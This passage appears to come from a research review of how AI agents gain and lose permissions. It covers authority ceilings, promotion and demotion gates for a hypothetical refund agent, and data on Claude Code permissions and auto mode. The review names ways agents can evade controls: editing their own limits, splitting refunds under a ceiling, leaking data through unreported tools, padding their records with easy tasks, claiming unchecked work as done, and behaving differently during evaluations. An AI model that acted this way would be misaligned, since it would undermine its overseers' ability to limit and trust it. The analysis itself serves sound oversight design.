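| The agent can't alter the checker or its records | The ceiling is in a settings file that the agent can edit |
| Each action relies on one grant only | The checker combines "any amount, on test orders" with "up to $50, on real orders" and allows a $400 refund on a real order |

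Failing open breaks the first assumption, because the checker never allowed a refund that runs after a timeout. The theorem doesn't cover that refund.

Zhang and Zhang give an example in which the second assumption fails. A coding agent may edit files and run tests, but it has no network access. The software around it then loads a network tool without notifying the checker, and the agent runs a test whose output goes to an outside server. The checker receives a request to run a test and allows it. It has applied its rule correctly to out-of-date information, and the agent can repeat the leak any number of times.

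Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem covers each effect separately. If reading customer records and emailing strangers are both within the ceiling, an agent that reads a record and then emails a stranger is also within it. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge this and say that confidentiality requires tracking where information goes. For example, once the agent has opened a customer's record, the shop could let it email only that customer. The theorem also doesn't cover whether an action is wise, so a $40 refund to a fraudster is still within the ceiling.

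### Three cases at the shop

Suppose the head of support issues a single grant at launch that also covers later promotions. Its ceiling includes reading orders, drafting refunds and issuing refunds of up to $50. The agent starts with reading and drafting only, and can gain more only after she checks a sample of its drafts and signs an approval. The grant remains valid through small corrections to the agent's instructions, updates to the refund tool from its current publisher, and the move from drafting refunds to issuing them. The grant has to cover that move because Zhang and Zhang count a new phase of work as a change, even if the agent itself stays the same.

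After a month, she approves the sample and the harness proposes letting the agent issue refunds of up to $20. This promotion is below the ceiling, so it takes effect without a new grant. If complaints rise, the harness can return the agent to drafting without anyone's approval.

**A request above the ceiling.** Two months later, she approves another sample and the harness proposes refunds of up to $100. The checker keeps only the part within the ceiling, so the new limit is $50. When a customer then claims $80, the checker refuses the refund. The manager can pay it herself, or the head of support can issue a larger grant.

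But the agent could pay the $80 as one refund of $50 and another of $30, both within the ceiling. To prevent this, the shop has to set the limit per order and have the payment system add up the refunds on each order. A limit on the number of actions helps too. If the grant allows 100 refunds, the total can't exceed $5,000.

The shop switches to a refund tool from another company. The new tool also pays at most $50, so it stays within the ceiling, but the envelope covers updates from the current publisher, not a change of publisher. Once the harness detects the change, the checker suspends the grant before the next protected action, and refunds stop until the head of support issues a new grant.

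Suspending the grant makes sense even when the new tool has the same limits as the old one, because the two may not be equally safe. For example, the new tool might pay twice when the harness retries a refund. The head of support approved an agent that used the old tool, so she may want to test the new one first. The suspension covers everything under the grant, including reading orders if that counts as a protected effect. The shop could avoid suspending both by issuing separate grants for reading orders and making refunds.

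### When the model or its surroundings change

Zhang and Zhang sort the changes that can make a grant out of date into six overlapping classes. The examples here are for the shop:

| What changes | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Model, instructions or memory | The vendor replaces the model | Test the agent again; continue only if the grant allows this kind of change |
| Tools and credentials | The refund tool can now issue store credit | Work out the agent's authority again; reduce it or request a limited grant |
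| Delegation | The agent starts a subagent to examine photos | Give the subagent only what its task needs |
| Phase of work | The agent moves from drafting to sending | Require a decision at the transition |
| Trusted content | The agent saves a line from a customer's email as a rule | Record where the rule came from; review it before any serious action |
| Enforcement | Somebody turns off logging | Fail closed; allow such changes only from outside the agent |

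A new model therefore doesn't always cancel a grant. The agent can continue if the envelope allows updates from the same vendor, but the grant stops if the envelope requires a particular model. If any changed byte ended the grant, no change would be missed, but harmless corrections would end it too. If the grant depended only on the list of tools, it would continue despite a new model, a poisoned memory or a move to riskier work.

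An envelope can also allow too much through a series of small changes. In Zhang and Zhang's example, a software package is added and then a setting is edited. The grant permits each change, but the two together open a network connection. This is again the problem of combined permissions, which Zhang and Zhang call the main open problem in their model. As a precaution, they suggest that before the checker allows an action, it also estimate everything the changed agent could now do.

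Another option is to suspend only part of the grant. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) ties authority to the evidence that supports it. If a test result applies only to the old model, replacing that model can remove the support for any authority that depended on the test. For example, the shop's agent might keep the right to read orders but lose the right to issue refunds, because the head of support had checked drafts written by the old model. This is less disruptive than a full suspension, but someone has to record which evidence supports which permission.

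The same approach can reduce an agent's authority even when the agent hasn't changed. In Shajari's example, tests of a trading agent apply only while market prices are fairly stable, so the agent may lose the right to trade alone during a crash. For the shop, a sample of drafts from an ordinary month may be weak evidence of how the agent will handle a surge in false claims.

A cut in authority also has to apply to actions that have been approved but not yet carried out. Suppose the checker approves a $45 refund, the refund enters a queue, and the shop then cuts the agent's limit to $20. Shajari numbers each version of an agent's authority and attaches the current number to every approval. The component that carries out the action refuses any approval with an old number. A prototype did this correctly in scripted tests with a simulated stockbroker, which is evidence that the mechanism can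 work but not that it prevents harm in real use. Shajari cites Zhang and Zhang's ceiling as the closest earlier work, so the two papers don't support the idea independently.

### Why an agent's own record can't raise its ceiling

Zhang and Zhang would let an agent gain authority after 500 refunds without a complaint, but only up to the ceiling, because the agent can influence its own record. It might write the log entries, run the tests or choose which cases to handle.

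Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can build a good reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Its record can then be misleading even if every entry is true. Suppose the shop's agent decides 99% of easy claims correctly but only 70% of disputed ones, and one claim in five is disputed. Its accuracy across all claims would be 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 70% = 93.2%. If it passes every disputed claim to an employee, its record will show 99%.

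An honest record can show that an agent usually handles refunds well, but it can't show how the agent would respond to an attacker's hidden instructions if the agent has never received any.

At worst, a misleading record lets the agent reach the ceiling too early, and the user has already accepted everything up to that ceiling. The shop can therefore use imperfect signals, such as complaint rates, to decide whether the agent's current limit should be $20 or $50.

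That protection would disappear if the record could also raise the ceiling. Suppose good results automatically raised the ceiling from $50 to $100, then to $500, and finally removed it. An agent that can produce its own good results could trigger every one of these changes. The guaranteed limit is the highest ceiling the agent can reach, and since the last change removes the ceiling, this shop would have had no guaranteed limit even on the first day.

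The same reasoning applies below the ceiling. If the agent can produce all the evidence needed to raise its refund limit from $20 to $50, the shop should treat $50 as the security limit from the start. The lower limit still reduces the damage from honest mistakes, but it protects against an attacker only if raising it requires something the agent can't produce, such as the head of support's signature or a test run by someone else. Even her signature is weak evidence if she relies on the agent's own summary of its drafts.

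Zhang and Zhang also expect active authority to drift up to the ceiling and stay there, because nothing in the model forces it down. They suggest removing permissions the agent hasn't used for a while. This reduces the agent's everyday exposure but not the worst case, since the agent can regain a permission the same way it first earned it.

### Choosing the ceiling

One objection is that a fixed ceiling will be either too low or too high. With a $50 ceiling, the agent can't help with an $80 lamp. If the shop sets the ceiling at $5,000 to avoid interruptions, the theorem still holds but guarantees very little.

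Zhang and Zhang reply that the ceiling is fixed only for the life of a grant. Active authority can grow or shrink under it as the work changes, and when useful work needs more than the ceiling allows, the user can issue a new grant with a new ceiling. They leave the choice of ceiling to product defaults, company policy or task-specific rules. They haven't measured how often harmless changes would suspend a grant or how often users would have to issue new ones, so it's unknown how disruptive the scheme would be in practice.

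*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) offers some evidence for the first part of this reply. In one task, a coding agent starts with access to one source file, its test and the test command. The task's rules also list a second file that the agent may request when it needs it. The system grants access to that file, then revokes it once the tests pass. The agent's explanation alone can never create a permission that the rules don't list.

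In controlled tests, temporary grants of this kind let agents finish work that a fixed, narrow set of permissions blocked. Santos-Grueiro also compared the system with a version that made the same grants but never removed them. The original rejected all 10 later attempts to reuse an expired permission, while the other version allowed all 10, a difference that follows almost directly from the design. More usefully, both versions completed the tasks equally well, so removing the permissions did not visibly hurt performance in this small test.

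The experiment doesn't settle where to put the outer limit, because someone had already listed the second file as one the agent might need. An agent that needs a file nobody thought of still can't open it until a person changes the rules.

New grants bring back part of the original problem, because the theorem's limit is the total of all the ceilings that users have issued. Suppose the head of support responds to blocked refunds by raising the ceiling from $50 to $80, then to $120, and then to $200. She might have refused $200 if asked for it in the first month, yet every step is a valid grant and the checker works correctly throughout. If she has to decide often, she may also start approving requests out of habit, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment seem to have done.

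The same thing can happen when two people each issue a grant. One manager lets the agent read customer records, another lets it email outside addresses, and neither sees that the agent can now email customer records to outsiders. Each request for a new grant should therefore list everything the agent could do with the new and existing grants combined. When a new grant is meant to replace an old one, the shop also has to revoke the old one, or the agent will keep both.

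## Proposed promotion procedures: the evidence a role needs before it gets more permissions

A ceiling limits how far a role's authority can grow, but the head of support also needs to know when to let the agent issue its first refund. That decision needs a gate that specifies the evidence required and names the person who decides. Many proposals describe levels of autonomy but give little detail on how an agent moves between them. For example, *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes four stages and would base progress on demonstrated reliability, but it doesn't define how much reliability is enough.

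### One promotion from start to finish

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) sets out a more exact procedure. The agent holds a separate level for each skill, so the shop could let it answer delivery questions alone long before allowing it to make any refunds.

| Level | What the agent may do | What people do | At the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-L0, observe only | Study the work and produce nothing | Carry out the work | The agent reads past claims and the employees' decisions |
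| L0, sandbox | Write isolated drafts for one skill | Review every draft before it takes effect | The agent drafts a refund and an employee enters it |
| L1, draft | Prepare outputs that are ready to run | Approve each one before it has an outside effect | The agent fills in the payment form and an employee presses "send" |
| L2, autonomous | Act alone under continuous monitoring | Step in when exceptions arise | The agent sends the money |

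The move to L0 requires only a period of observation and a person's explicit authorization. Each later promotion must pass a formula. The shop divides the agent's outputs into consecutive windows that don't overlap, and calculates a correction rate ρ for each window, which is the share of outputs that a person had to correct. The formula has four conditions:

- **C1:** ρ is lower than it was three windows earlier.
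- **C2:** ρ is at or below a fixed limit.
- **Q1:** a set share of the outputs reach an acceptable quality score. This applies only if the shop has a validated way to score quality.
- ***H* = 1:** a person has recorded an authorization.

The rule is then:

promote ⇔ C1 and C2 and (Q1 or no validated scorer) and *H* = 1

Suppose each window holds 100 drafts, the limit is 2%, and employees correct 6, 4, 3 and 1 drafts in the first four windows. The latest correction rate, 1%, is below both the limit and the 6% rate three windows earlier. The head of support can now sign to move the skill from L0 to L1, and it stays at L0 until she does.

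The system lowers the skill's level automatically if the correction rate rises above a separate threshold, or if incoming requests look too different from those the agent has handled before. To regain the level, the agent has to satisfy the whole formula again, and a person has to give a new authorization.

### Problems with the correction rate

An agent can't pass C1 if employees corrected none of its drafts three windows ago, because its current correction rate can't be lower than zero. This means an agent with a perfect record can't be promoted. An agent that isn't improving can also pass C1 by luck. If its true correction rate stays at 2%, the later of two 100-draft windows will have fewer corrections than the earlier one about 40% of the time.

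Small windows make C2 unreliable too. An agent with a true correction rate of 5%, well above the 2% limit, would pass both C1 and C2 in about one window in nine. A shop with 10,000 drafts a month fills 100 windows, so this agent would qualify about 11 times a month. Weber and Taneja let the user choose the window size and the limit. The head of support would be wise to look at more than the latest window before signing.

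The rate also counts every correction equally, whether an employee fixed a comma or stopped a refund on the wrong order. For a decision about money, the shop should probably count only the corrections that change who gets paid or how much.

A more serious problem is that the correction rate depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. If 10% of the agent's drafts are wrong and the reviewer catches only 13.6% of them, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught, the correction rate is 1.4% and the agent passes C2. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low rate can mean the reviewer has stopped checking, and they recommend planting known errors from time to time. For example, if the manager catches 25 of 50 planted errors, the shop should double the correction rate before comparing it with the limit.

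Planted errors can also show whether reviewers miss errors because of their workload. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, suggest comparing what reviewers catch under their normal load with what careful checkers find with enough time. They would also set a maximum load for each reviewer, and slow the agents down or add reviewers when the work exceeds it.

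At L2 the correction rate becomes harder to measure, because nobody reviews every output. An employee who never sees a bad refund can't correct it, so the rate may fall right after a promotion even if the agent gets worse. The shop therefore needs to keep checking a random sample of the refunds the agent sends.

### Separating claims from proof

An agent's record can also be wrong because it counts unchecked work as finished. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, measured this in 45 real sessions of one developer using a coding agent. They estimate that 23.4% of the episodes in which the agent changed code ended with no independent check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17% to 36%). Of the 322 to-do items the agent marked complete after editing code, 186 (58%) had no check between the edit and the mark.

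Khan and K S propose five levels for coding agents, from L0, where the agent only suggests code, to L4, where it merges and deploys changes unattended. Each level above L0 has an evidence requirement:

- **L1, edit files with approval:** the log separates edits that succeeded from edits the agent only attempted, and the human sees the rate of unchecked work.
- **L2, edit without approval at each step:** independent evidence supports every claim of completion or the system flags the claim, the rate of unchecked work is below a target, and no credentials leak into the records.
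- **L3, run several agents that build on each other's work:** the log identifies the exact version of every file that passes between sessions, and at least 95% of completion claims have proof. In the 45 sessions, 42% did.
- **L4, deploy unattended:** each product carries a signed record of its origin, independent tests confirm that tasks succeeded, and the agent loses the level automatically if its results get worse.

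The shop needs the payment system's record to prove that a refund was issued, because a "refund issued" line in the agent's log shows only that the agent reported one. The shop also has to start keeping this evidence at launch, because it can't recreate missing records later.

Nobody has tested these gates, and the prototype couldn't yet enforce them. It detects that a check ran but not whether the check passed, so a failed test counts as proof. The measured rate of unchecked work also depends heavily on what counts as a check. On the same sessions, the first version of the classifier put the rate at 42.1% and the fourth put it at 25.1% before a statistical correction, largely because the later version recognized other kinds of check, such as opening the edited page in a browser. The later definition is better, but a change like this could let an agent pass a gate without behaving any differently.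 A shop should therefore settle its definition of a good refund before it starts counting.

The scheme also doesn't specify who decides the level, because a scorecard determines it. Khan and K S leave enforcement to separate software that they haven't built.

### Evidence that stops applying

Shajari's scheme ties an agent's authority to evidence and distinguishes valid evidence from applicable evidence. A clean sample of refunds from March may still be valid in December, but it may not apply to holiday returns. An agent that loses authority for this reason can regain it when ordinary conditions return or a new sample covers the holidays.

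An agent's record is harder to use as evidence for promotion when the agent learns from its work. Weber and Taneja's system stores human corrections and uses them to steer later drafts, and it may eventually retrain the model on them. The record then covers a series of slightly different versions of the agent. Shajari doesn't assume that an agent keeps its authority after it learns something.

Shajari also divides authority into several dimensions, including permissions, limits and required approvals. This would allow a more gradual move from L1 to L2, where a person goes from approving every refund to approving none. For example, the shop could let the agent send refunds of up to $20 without approval while an employee still approves larger ones.

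### What official guidance recommends

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK recommend widening an agent's access and independence in phases. Continuous evaluation should determine when to expand them and when to roll them back. Agents must not change their own privileges, and software should automatically restrict an agent's permissions when the agent behaves unexpectedly. The agencies give no thresholds for these changes. They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which could rule out issuing refunds.

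A hypothetical procurement agent illustrates the danger of a single evaluation. A company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at launch. An attacker later compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to gain enough authority to change contracts and approve payments.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Under the framework, an organization can widen an agent's use by adding users, tools or systems. By default, permissions should last for a session or a set time, and nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. IMDA suggests a light review for small changes to an agent's instructions,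 and a full governance review for a new model or a change in autonomy.

IMDA also describes a real rollout by GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. In October 2025, GovTech gave its own staff two coding agents for use on low-risk systems, with no connections to outside tool servers. During this phase, it built central logging and a controlled way to reach approved tools. It has since begun extending the agents to other public agencies, with contractors to follow. GovTech widened access partly because its controls were ready, whereas Weber and Taneja's formula is based only on the agent's work.

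Dayos, a business automation company, sets autonomy by the type of task. Its agent handles 60% of internal IT tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample. An engineer approves the agent's proposed fixes for another 30%. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include changes to security and permissions. A good record on password resets therefore doesn't earn the agent any authority over security settings.

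Reid and colleagues wrote their report for the Australian government, but it isn't government policy. They raise the possibility of assessing an agent like an apprentice, gathering evidence over time, because an assessor can't list everything a general-purpose agent might do. They point out that an AI system can't face sanctions or answer for its actions. This weakens the comparison, since an apprentice who misuses their access can be fired. They also recommend testing the whole system in increasingly realistic settings, because agents that are safe on their own can fail when they work together.

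| Proposal | Who decides | Evidence for promotion | How long it lasts | What triggers demotion or review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and Taneja | A person, who records the authorization | Low and falling correction rate; quality scores if available | Until demotion | Too many corrections or unfamiliar requests; automatic |
| Khan and K S | A scorecard | Proof of completed work, traceable files, independent tests | Until demotion | A measure crosses its threshold; automatic |
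| Shajari | Software, under a policy and a ceiling that people set | Valid evidence that fits current conditions | While the evidence applies | The evidence no longer supports the authority |
| Australian Signals Directorate | The operator | Continuous evaluation | Short-lived credentials for high-impact actions | Failures or unexpected behavior |
| IMDA | The organization, through a governance review | Testing and monitoring | A session or set time by default | New model, changed tools or worse performance |
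| Reid and colleagues | The deploying organization | Staged tests of the whole system | Time limit on each agent | Reviewers can revoke access or force manual work |

None of these works tests whether its procedure promotes the right agents. Shajari's scripted trading tests include cuts in authority and recoveries, but they don't check whether the rules choose the right level of authority. GovTech and Dayos describe real use without a comparison group.

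Weber and Taneja tested the quality of answers, using a second model to score responses to 40 to 60 prompts per setup. The average score was 0.717 when the system only retrieved documents, and 0.957 after it had organized an expert's methods. No agent moved up or down a level. When the topics changed, the average fell only to 0.930, but the score for giving a clear next step was 0.770. A demotion rule based only on the average could miss a drop like this.

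### What 3,000 clean refunds can show

Suppose the shop checks *n* refunds and finds none that are bad. If each refund independently has a chance *p* of being bad, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

If the true rate of bad refunds were above 3/*n*, an agent would process *n* refunds without a bad one less than 5% of the time. For 3,000 refunds, 3/*n* is 0.1%. At 10,000 refunds a month, a 0.1% rate would still mean an average of ten bad refunds a month, or up to $500 with a limit of $50 per refund.

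One bad refund doesn't have to end the count, but the shop then needs a larger sample to support the same claim:

| Bad refunds found | 95% upper bound | Refunds needed to support "below 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / *n* | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / *n* | about 4,750 |
| 2 | 6.3 / *n* | about 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8 / *n* | about 7,750 |

The shop should decide the sample size in advance and count every failure in it. If it instead restarted the count after each failure and promoted the agent at the first clean run of 3,000, nearly any agent would eventually pass. An agent that gets one refund in 1,000 wrong would need about 19,000 refunds on average to produce such a run, which takes less than two months at this shop.

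The amount of evidence the shop needs depends on what a mistake costs. If a human review costs $2 and a bad refund loses *L* dollars, then dropping the review saves money when *p* is below 2/*L*. To support *p* being that low, the shop needs about 3*L*/2 refunds with no bad ones, which is 75 refunds with a $50 limit, 750 with a $500 limit and 7,500 with a $5,000 limit. A low limit lets the shop promote the agent on modest evidence, at least if ordinary mistakes are the only danger.

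The calculation also assumes that the shop notices every bad refund. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of them, finding no bad refunds among 3,000 supports an upper bound of about 0.7% on the bad-refund rate, or 73 bad refunds a month.

Errors may also come in batches. Suppose the agent misreads one supplier's warranty terms and gets every claim on that supplier's products wrong. If the 3,000 refunds cover only 60 suppliers, they are closer to 60 trials than to 3,000, and the shop can rule out only problems that affect about 5% of suppliers or more.

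Keeping a separate record for each skill also leaves less evidence for each one. If the shop splits the 3,000 refunds evenly among ten kinds of claim, each kind has 300, which is only enough to support an error rate below 1%. But a combined record could hide a kind of claim that the agent usually gets wrong.

### Where the inference fails

A clean record of drafting refunds is weak evidence that an agent can issue them safely. A drafting agent never handles a payment that times out, so its record can't show whether it would pay twice. Employees also stop some bad drafts before they cost anything. Once dishonest customers discover that the agent pays instantly, they may send more false claims and write them more carefully. L1 provides some evidence about payment errors, because the agent prepares real payments while an employee still approves each one. It doesn't show how customers will respond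 when the agent pays without approval.

Conditions can also change after the sample, and the 3/*n* bound applies only to refunds like those in it.

Strictly speaking, a new model version resets *n* to zero, because the old refunds came from a different system. At 10,000 refunds a month, the shop can collect another 3,000 in nine days. A shop with 300 a month needs ten months, and the vendor may replace the model before then. For an action that happens 20 times a year, such as a database migration, 3,000 trials would take 150 years. A company can't justify autonomy for rare actions by counting successes, so it needs to limit the damage they can do or require a person's approval.

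Replaying old cases is a partial solution. Khan and K S propose running each new version on the same set of tasks. The shop could do this by testing a new model on 3,000 stored claims with known correct outcomes. This would quickly reveal many new errors, but the stored claims can't include tricks that customers haven't tried yet.

An agent may also behave differently when it has more power. A drafting agent has no payment tool to misuse, so even a million good drafts may not reveal whether it would misuse one. The shop can test this with a fake payment system, but the agent may respond to signs that the system is fake. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may change their behavior during evaluations. It is safer to promote the agent in small steps under a low limit, and to treat the first refunds at each new level as a new sample.

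### Why demotion should need less evidence

A few failures can contradict a claim that failures are rare, even though supporting that claim takes thousands of successes. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, the chance of two or more bad refunds among 100 is about one in 215, so if the shop sees two, it has good reason to doubt the rate that justified the promotion.

Wrongly demoting an agent is also less harmful than wrongly letting it keep its permissions, because the first mistake takes up some of the shop's staff time, while the second can go on losing money until somebody acts. This supports Weber and Taneja's choice to make demotion automatic but require a person for promotion.

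But a sensitive trigger will also demote good agents. Suppose the shop checks every refund in windows of 100, with 10,000 refunds a month:

| Demote after this many bad refunds in 100 | A good agent (0.1% bad) crosses the trigger | An agent at 2% bad crosses it after, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 9 or 10 times a month | 115 refunds |
| 2 or more | About once every two months | 170 refunds |
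| 3 or more | About once every five and a half years | 310 refunds |

At this shop, waiting for three bad refunds seems better than waiting for two. It avoids nearly all false alarms, but a failing agent makes about three more bad refunds before the trigger stops it, which costs up to $150. With a $5,000 limit, the same delay could cost $15,000, so the shop might accept a false alarm every two months to shorten the delay.

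If employees check only one refund in 20, detection takes 20 times as long. The shop would then process about 6,200 refunds, 124 of them bad, before employees found three bad ones. Sampling saves review time, but a shop that samples needs a more sensitive trigger or a lower limit. Some events, such as the agent trying to use a stolen password, should trigger demotion the first time they happen.

If a false alarm demotes the agent and it must produce another 3,000 clean refunds under full review, the shop pays $6,000 when each review costs $2. A faster return to the higher level is reasonable when the agent wasn't at fault. Weber and Taneja distinguish a decline in the agent's performance from a change in the expert's methods or in the scoring. For example, if the shop shortens its returns period from 60 days to 30 and employees start correcting more drafts, giving the agent the new policy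 matters more than repeating the trial. The agent should still stay at the lower level until somebody has found the cause, because the shop loses money on the extra refunds whether or not the agent is at fault.

Outsiders can also exploit automatic demotion to cause an outage. A group that sends the shop hundreds of strange claims could push the agent back to drafting and delay every honest customer's refund. The risk seems worth taking because the attackers would gain little money.

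The shop also needs people who can take over refund reviews if the agent is demoted. At 10,000 refunds a month and four minutes each, full review takes about 22 hours a day, or roughly three full-time employees working every day of the month. If the shop moved those employees to other jobs after the promotion, a demotion would create a queue that nobody could clear. Reviewers' skills also fade, so Reid and colleagues suggest leaving a share of decisions to people to keep them in practice. Before promoting the agent, the shop should decide who would review its refunds if it demoted the agent the next day.

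## Usage data: how permissions widen without a formal decision

The promotion procedures require somebody to sign before an agent gains permissions, but in everyday use an agent often gains them because somebody is tired of answering approval prompts. The best data on this come from Anthropic, which can see how people use Claude Code. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, and it published most of these figures to justify changing the product's default.

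### What a 97% approval rate shows

According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Anthropic infers that many users approve commands by reflex.

On its own, the 97% approval rate is weak evidence of inattention. If one prompt in 500 showed a dangerous command, a perfectly attentive user who refused only those would approve 99.8% of prompts, almost the same rate as someone who approves everything.

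The comparison with plans has a problem too. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that a user who wants to change a plan chooses "No, keep planning" and tells Claude what to alter. So many of the rejected plans were probably drafts that users wanted to improve, whereas a command to run the tests leaves little to improve. The tester experiment, in which people blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands, is better evidence of inattention.

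In an earlier article on how it built auto mode, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. If the two figures are comparable, refusals fell from 7% to 3%. This is slightly odd because users were also storing more allow rules, which remove familiar prompts and leave unfamiliar ones, so attentive users should have refused a larger share. But Claude may also have started proposing better commands, so the drop is only weak evidence that users became less attentive.

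### How one click becomes a standing grant

Suppose Claude tries to run the tests for the shop's returns page. The prompt offers the programmer "Yes" and "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *", where the star stands for any text. If she picks the second, Claude Code writes an allow rule into a settings file at the top of the project. Anthropic says the rule then covers future sessions anywhere in that project, including its subfolders and linked working copies.

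Her click grants permission for every command in this project that begins with "npm test", and the permission lasts until somebody deletes it. An approval that covers more than one file edit, however, ends with the session. If she approves several commands joined together, one click can save up to five rules.

Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow. This helps, but the user may not foresee how the rule combines with other permissions. For example, a test command runs whatever code the test files contain, so an agent allowed to edit and run tests can run almost any code unless a sandbox limits it.

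A single permission rule can be very broad. In *Claude Code (Part 4)*, a developer describes choosing "don't ask again" the first time Claude ran "pwsh", the command that starts PowerShell. Claude Code stored a rule allowing every command that begins with "pwsh". Because PowerShell is a full scripting language, the rule allowed any script in that project, although the prompt had been about one command.

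### How many users have widened their agent's permissions

Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow rule for shell commands. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, which are almost as broad. The 5% and 43% are probably shares of all active users, in which case about 97% of the people with a shell rule have one that lets Claude run nearly anything. If they are shares of the people with rules, about half do.

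The share of users with a shell rule was growing by about one percentage point a week, too slowly for any single week to look like a change of policy. Ignoring people who joined or left, roughly one in 50 users without a rule added one each week. Because the rules don't expire, the share can keep rising without anyone becoming more relaxed about risk.

Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which turns off the classifier and nearly all permission prompts, though deny rules still apply. It also found that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

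The 25% is hard to interpret as a measure of danger because Anthropic doesn't report how many of these sessions ran in isolated environments, the only places it recommends using bypass mode. A session that bypasses checks on a disposable copy of the shop's website may be safer than a manually approved session on a laptop that holds the production password. Heavy users also start more sessions, so the share of users who bypass checks may differ from 25%.

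### What changes with experience

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) studied how users' habits change. New users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026). Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of turns to 9%, where a turn is the work Claude does in response to one message.

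Anthropic thinks experienced users stop approving each step and instead let Claude work, interrupting when something looks wrong. This would explain why both numbers rise. Users who approve every command can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so they have less reason to interrupt.

Monitoring gives weaker protection than approval for irreversible actions. If the programmer sees Claude editing the wrong page, she can stop it and restore the old version, but if she sees it delete the order database, interrupting only prevents the next command. The 9% is how often experienced users intervened, which may differ from how often they should have.

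Anthropic says the gradual increase in automatic approval suggests growing trust, but acknowledges that part of it may come from users adjusting the settings to their taste, because the default at the time required approval for each action. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with agents from the beginning. None of these explanations involves anyone comparing the agent's error rate with a limit before giving it more freedom.

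Anthropic also argues that users give models less autonomy than the models could handle, which it calls a "deployment overhang". It cites an estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours with a 50% success rate. An agent that fails half of its long tasks may be worth using when failure only wastes time, but the estimate is a poor basis for widening permissions because it doesn't measure how often the agent does something harmful along the way.

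### How auto mode became the default

Users weren't the only ones widening permissions. Anthropic changed the product's starting point several times in 2026.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on March 24 as a research preview for the Team plan and recommended using it in isolated environments. An older version of the documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, says that an administrator on Team and Enterprise plans had to enable it before developers could turn it on. Anthropic added auto mode to the Pro plan in its May 18–22 releases. In the first week of June, Anthropic (2026) made it available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to developers who opted in. Auto mode became generally available on July 10.

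Since then, Anthropic has reversed who needs to act:

| When in 2026 | Change | Who has to act | Evidence Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Research preview | Anyone who wants auto mode | Tests of the classifier, including a 17% miss rate on 52 real cases of overreach |
| August 14 | Default for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans | Anyone who doesn't want it | The tester experiment, flagged sessions, outside tests and productivity figures |
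| September to early November | Default on all plans and providers | Anyone who doesn't want it | The August evidence; Anthropic had announced this step then |
| Late October | Default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans | Anyone who doesn't want it | The August evidence, which covers only Claude Code |

The default has exceptions. For example, organizations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law still start in Manual mode.

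Anthropic decided each step and presented evidence. This was a gate in the sense the promotion procedures use, but the named decider was the vendor. A company that did nothing went from having its developers approve commands to having a classifier approve them. Claude Code shows a notice the first time the new default applies, and Anthropic promised to notify Enterprise administrators in advance. At the shop, though, the programmer may see the notice instead of the person responsible for the order database.

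#### Whose permissions the default widened

The effect of auto mode depends on how a user worked before. Users who approved everything probably gained protection, as did those with a rule allowing all Python commands, because auto mode suspends that rule. But Anthropic wrote in its earlier article that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves each action. The August evidence doesn't contradict this, because it compares the classifier with typical reviewers, not careful ones.

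The new default also doesn't automatically apply to the users who would gain the most from it. If users have chosen another mode, including bypass mode, Claude Code keeps it and at most asks once whether they want to switch. The change mainly affects people who never chose a mode, including careful reviewers who were content with Manual.

Some prompts combine a decision about the work with a decision about permissions. When Claude presents a plan, one of the choices is "Yes, and use auto mode", which approves the plan and changes how Claude Code checks everything that follows. On August 26, Anthropic added a similar choice, "Yes, and switch to auto mode", to prompts for shell commands. Claude Code also offers to make auto mode a user's default. On August 28, Anthropic delayed this offer until the user had finished typing. Before that, pressing Enter to send a message could have accepted it.

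Updates can also narrow permissions. Since September 1, a project's settings files can no longer start a session in bypass mode, so a developer who downloads someone else's project doesn't inherit that setting.

A change on November 9, by contrast, mostly loosened permissions for mods, which are add-ons for Claude Code that Claude can write itself. In auto and bypass modes, the mods Claude writes now turn on without the user's approval. Tool calls made by mods also no longer trigger a permission prompt, even when the user has stored a rule that requires one, though deny rules and company policy still apply. A company that relies on "ask" rules would have to read the release notes to learn that those rules no longer cover these calls.

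#### Productivity and customer reports

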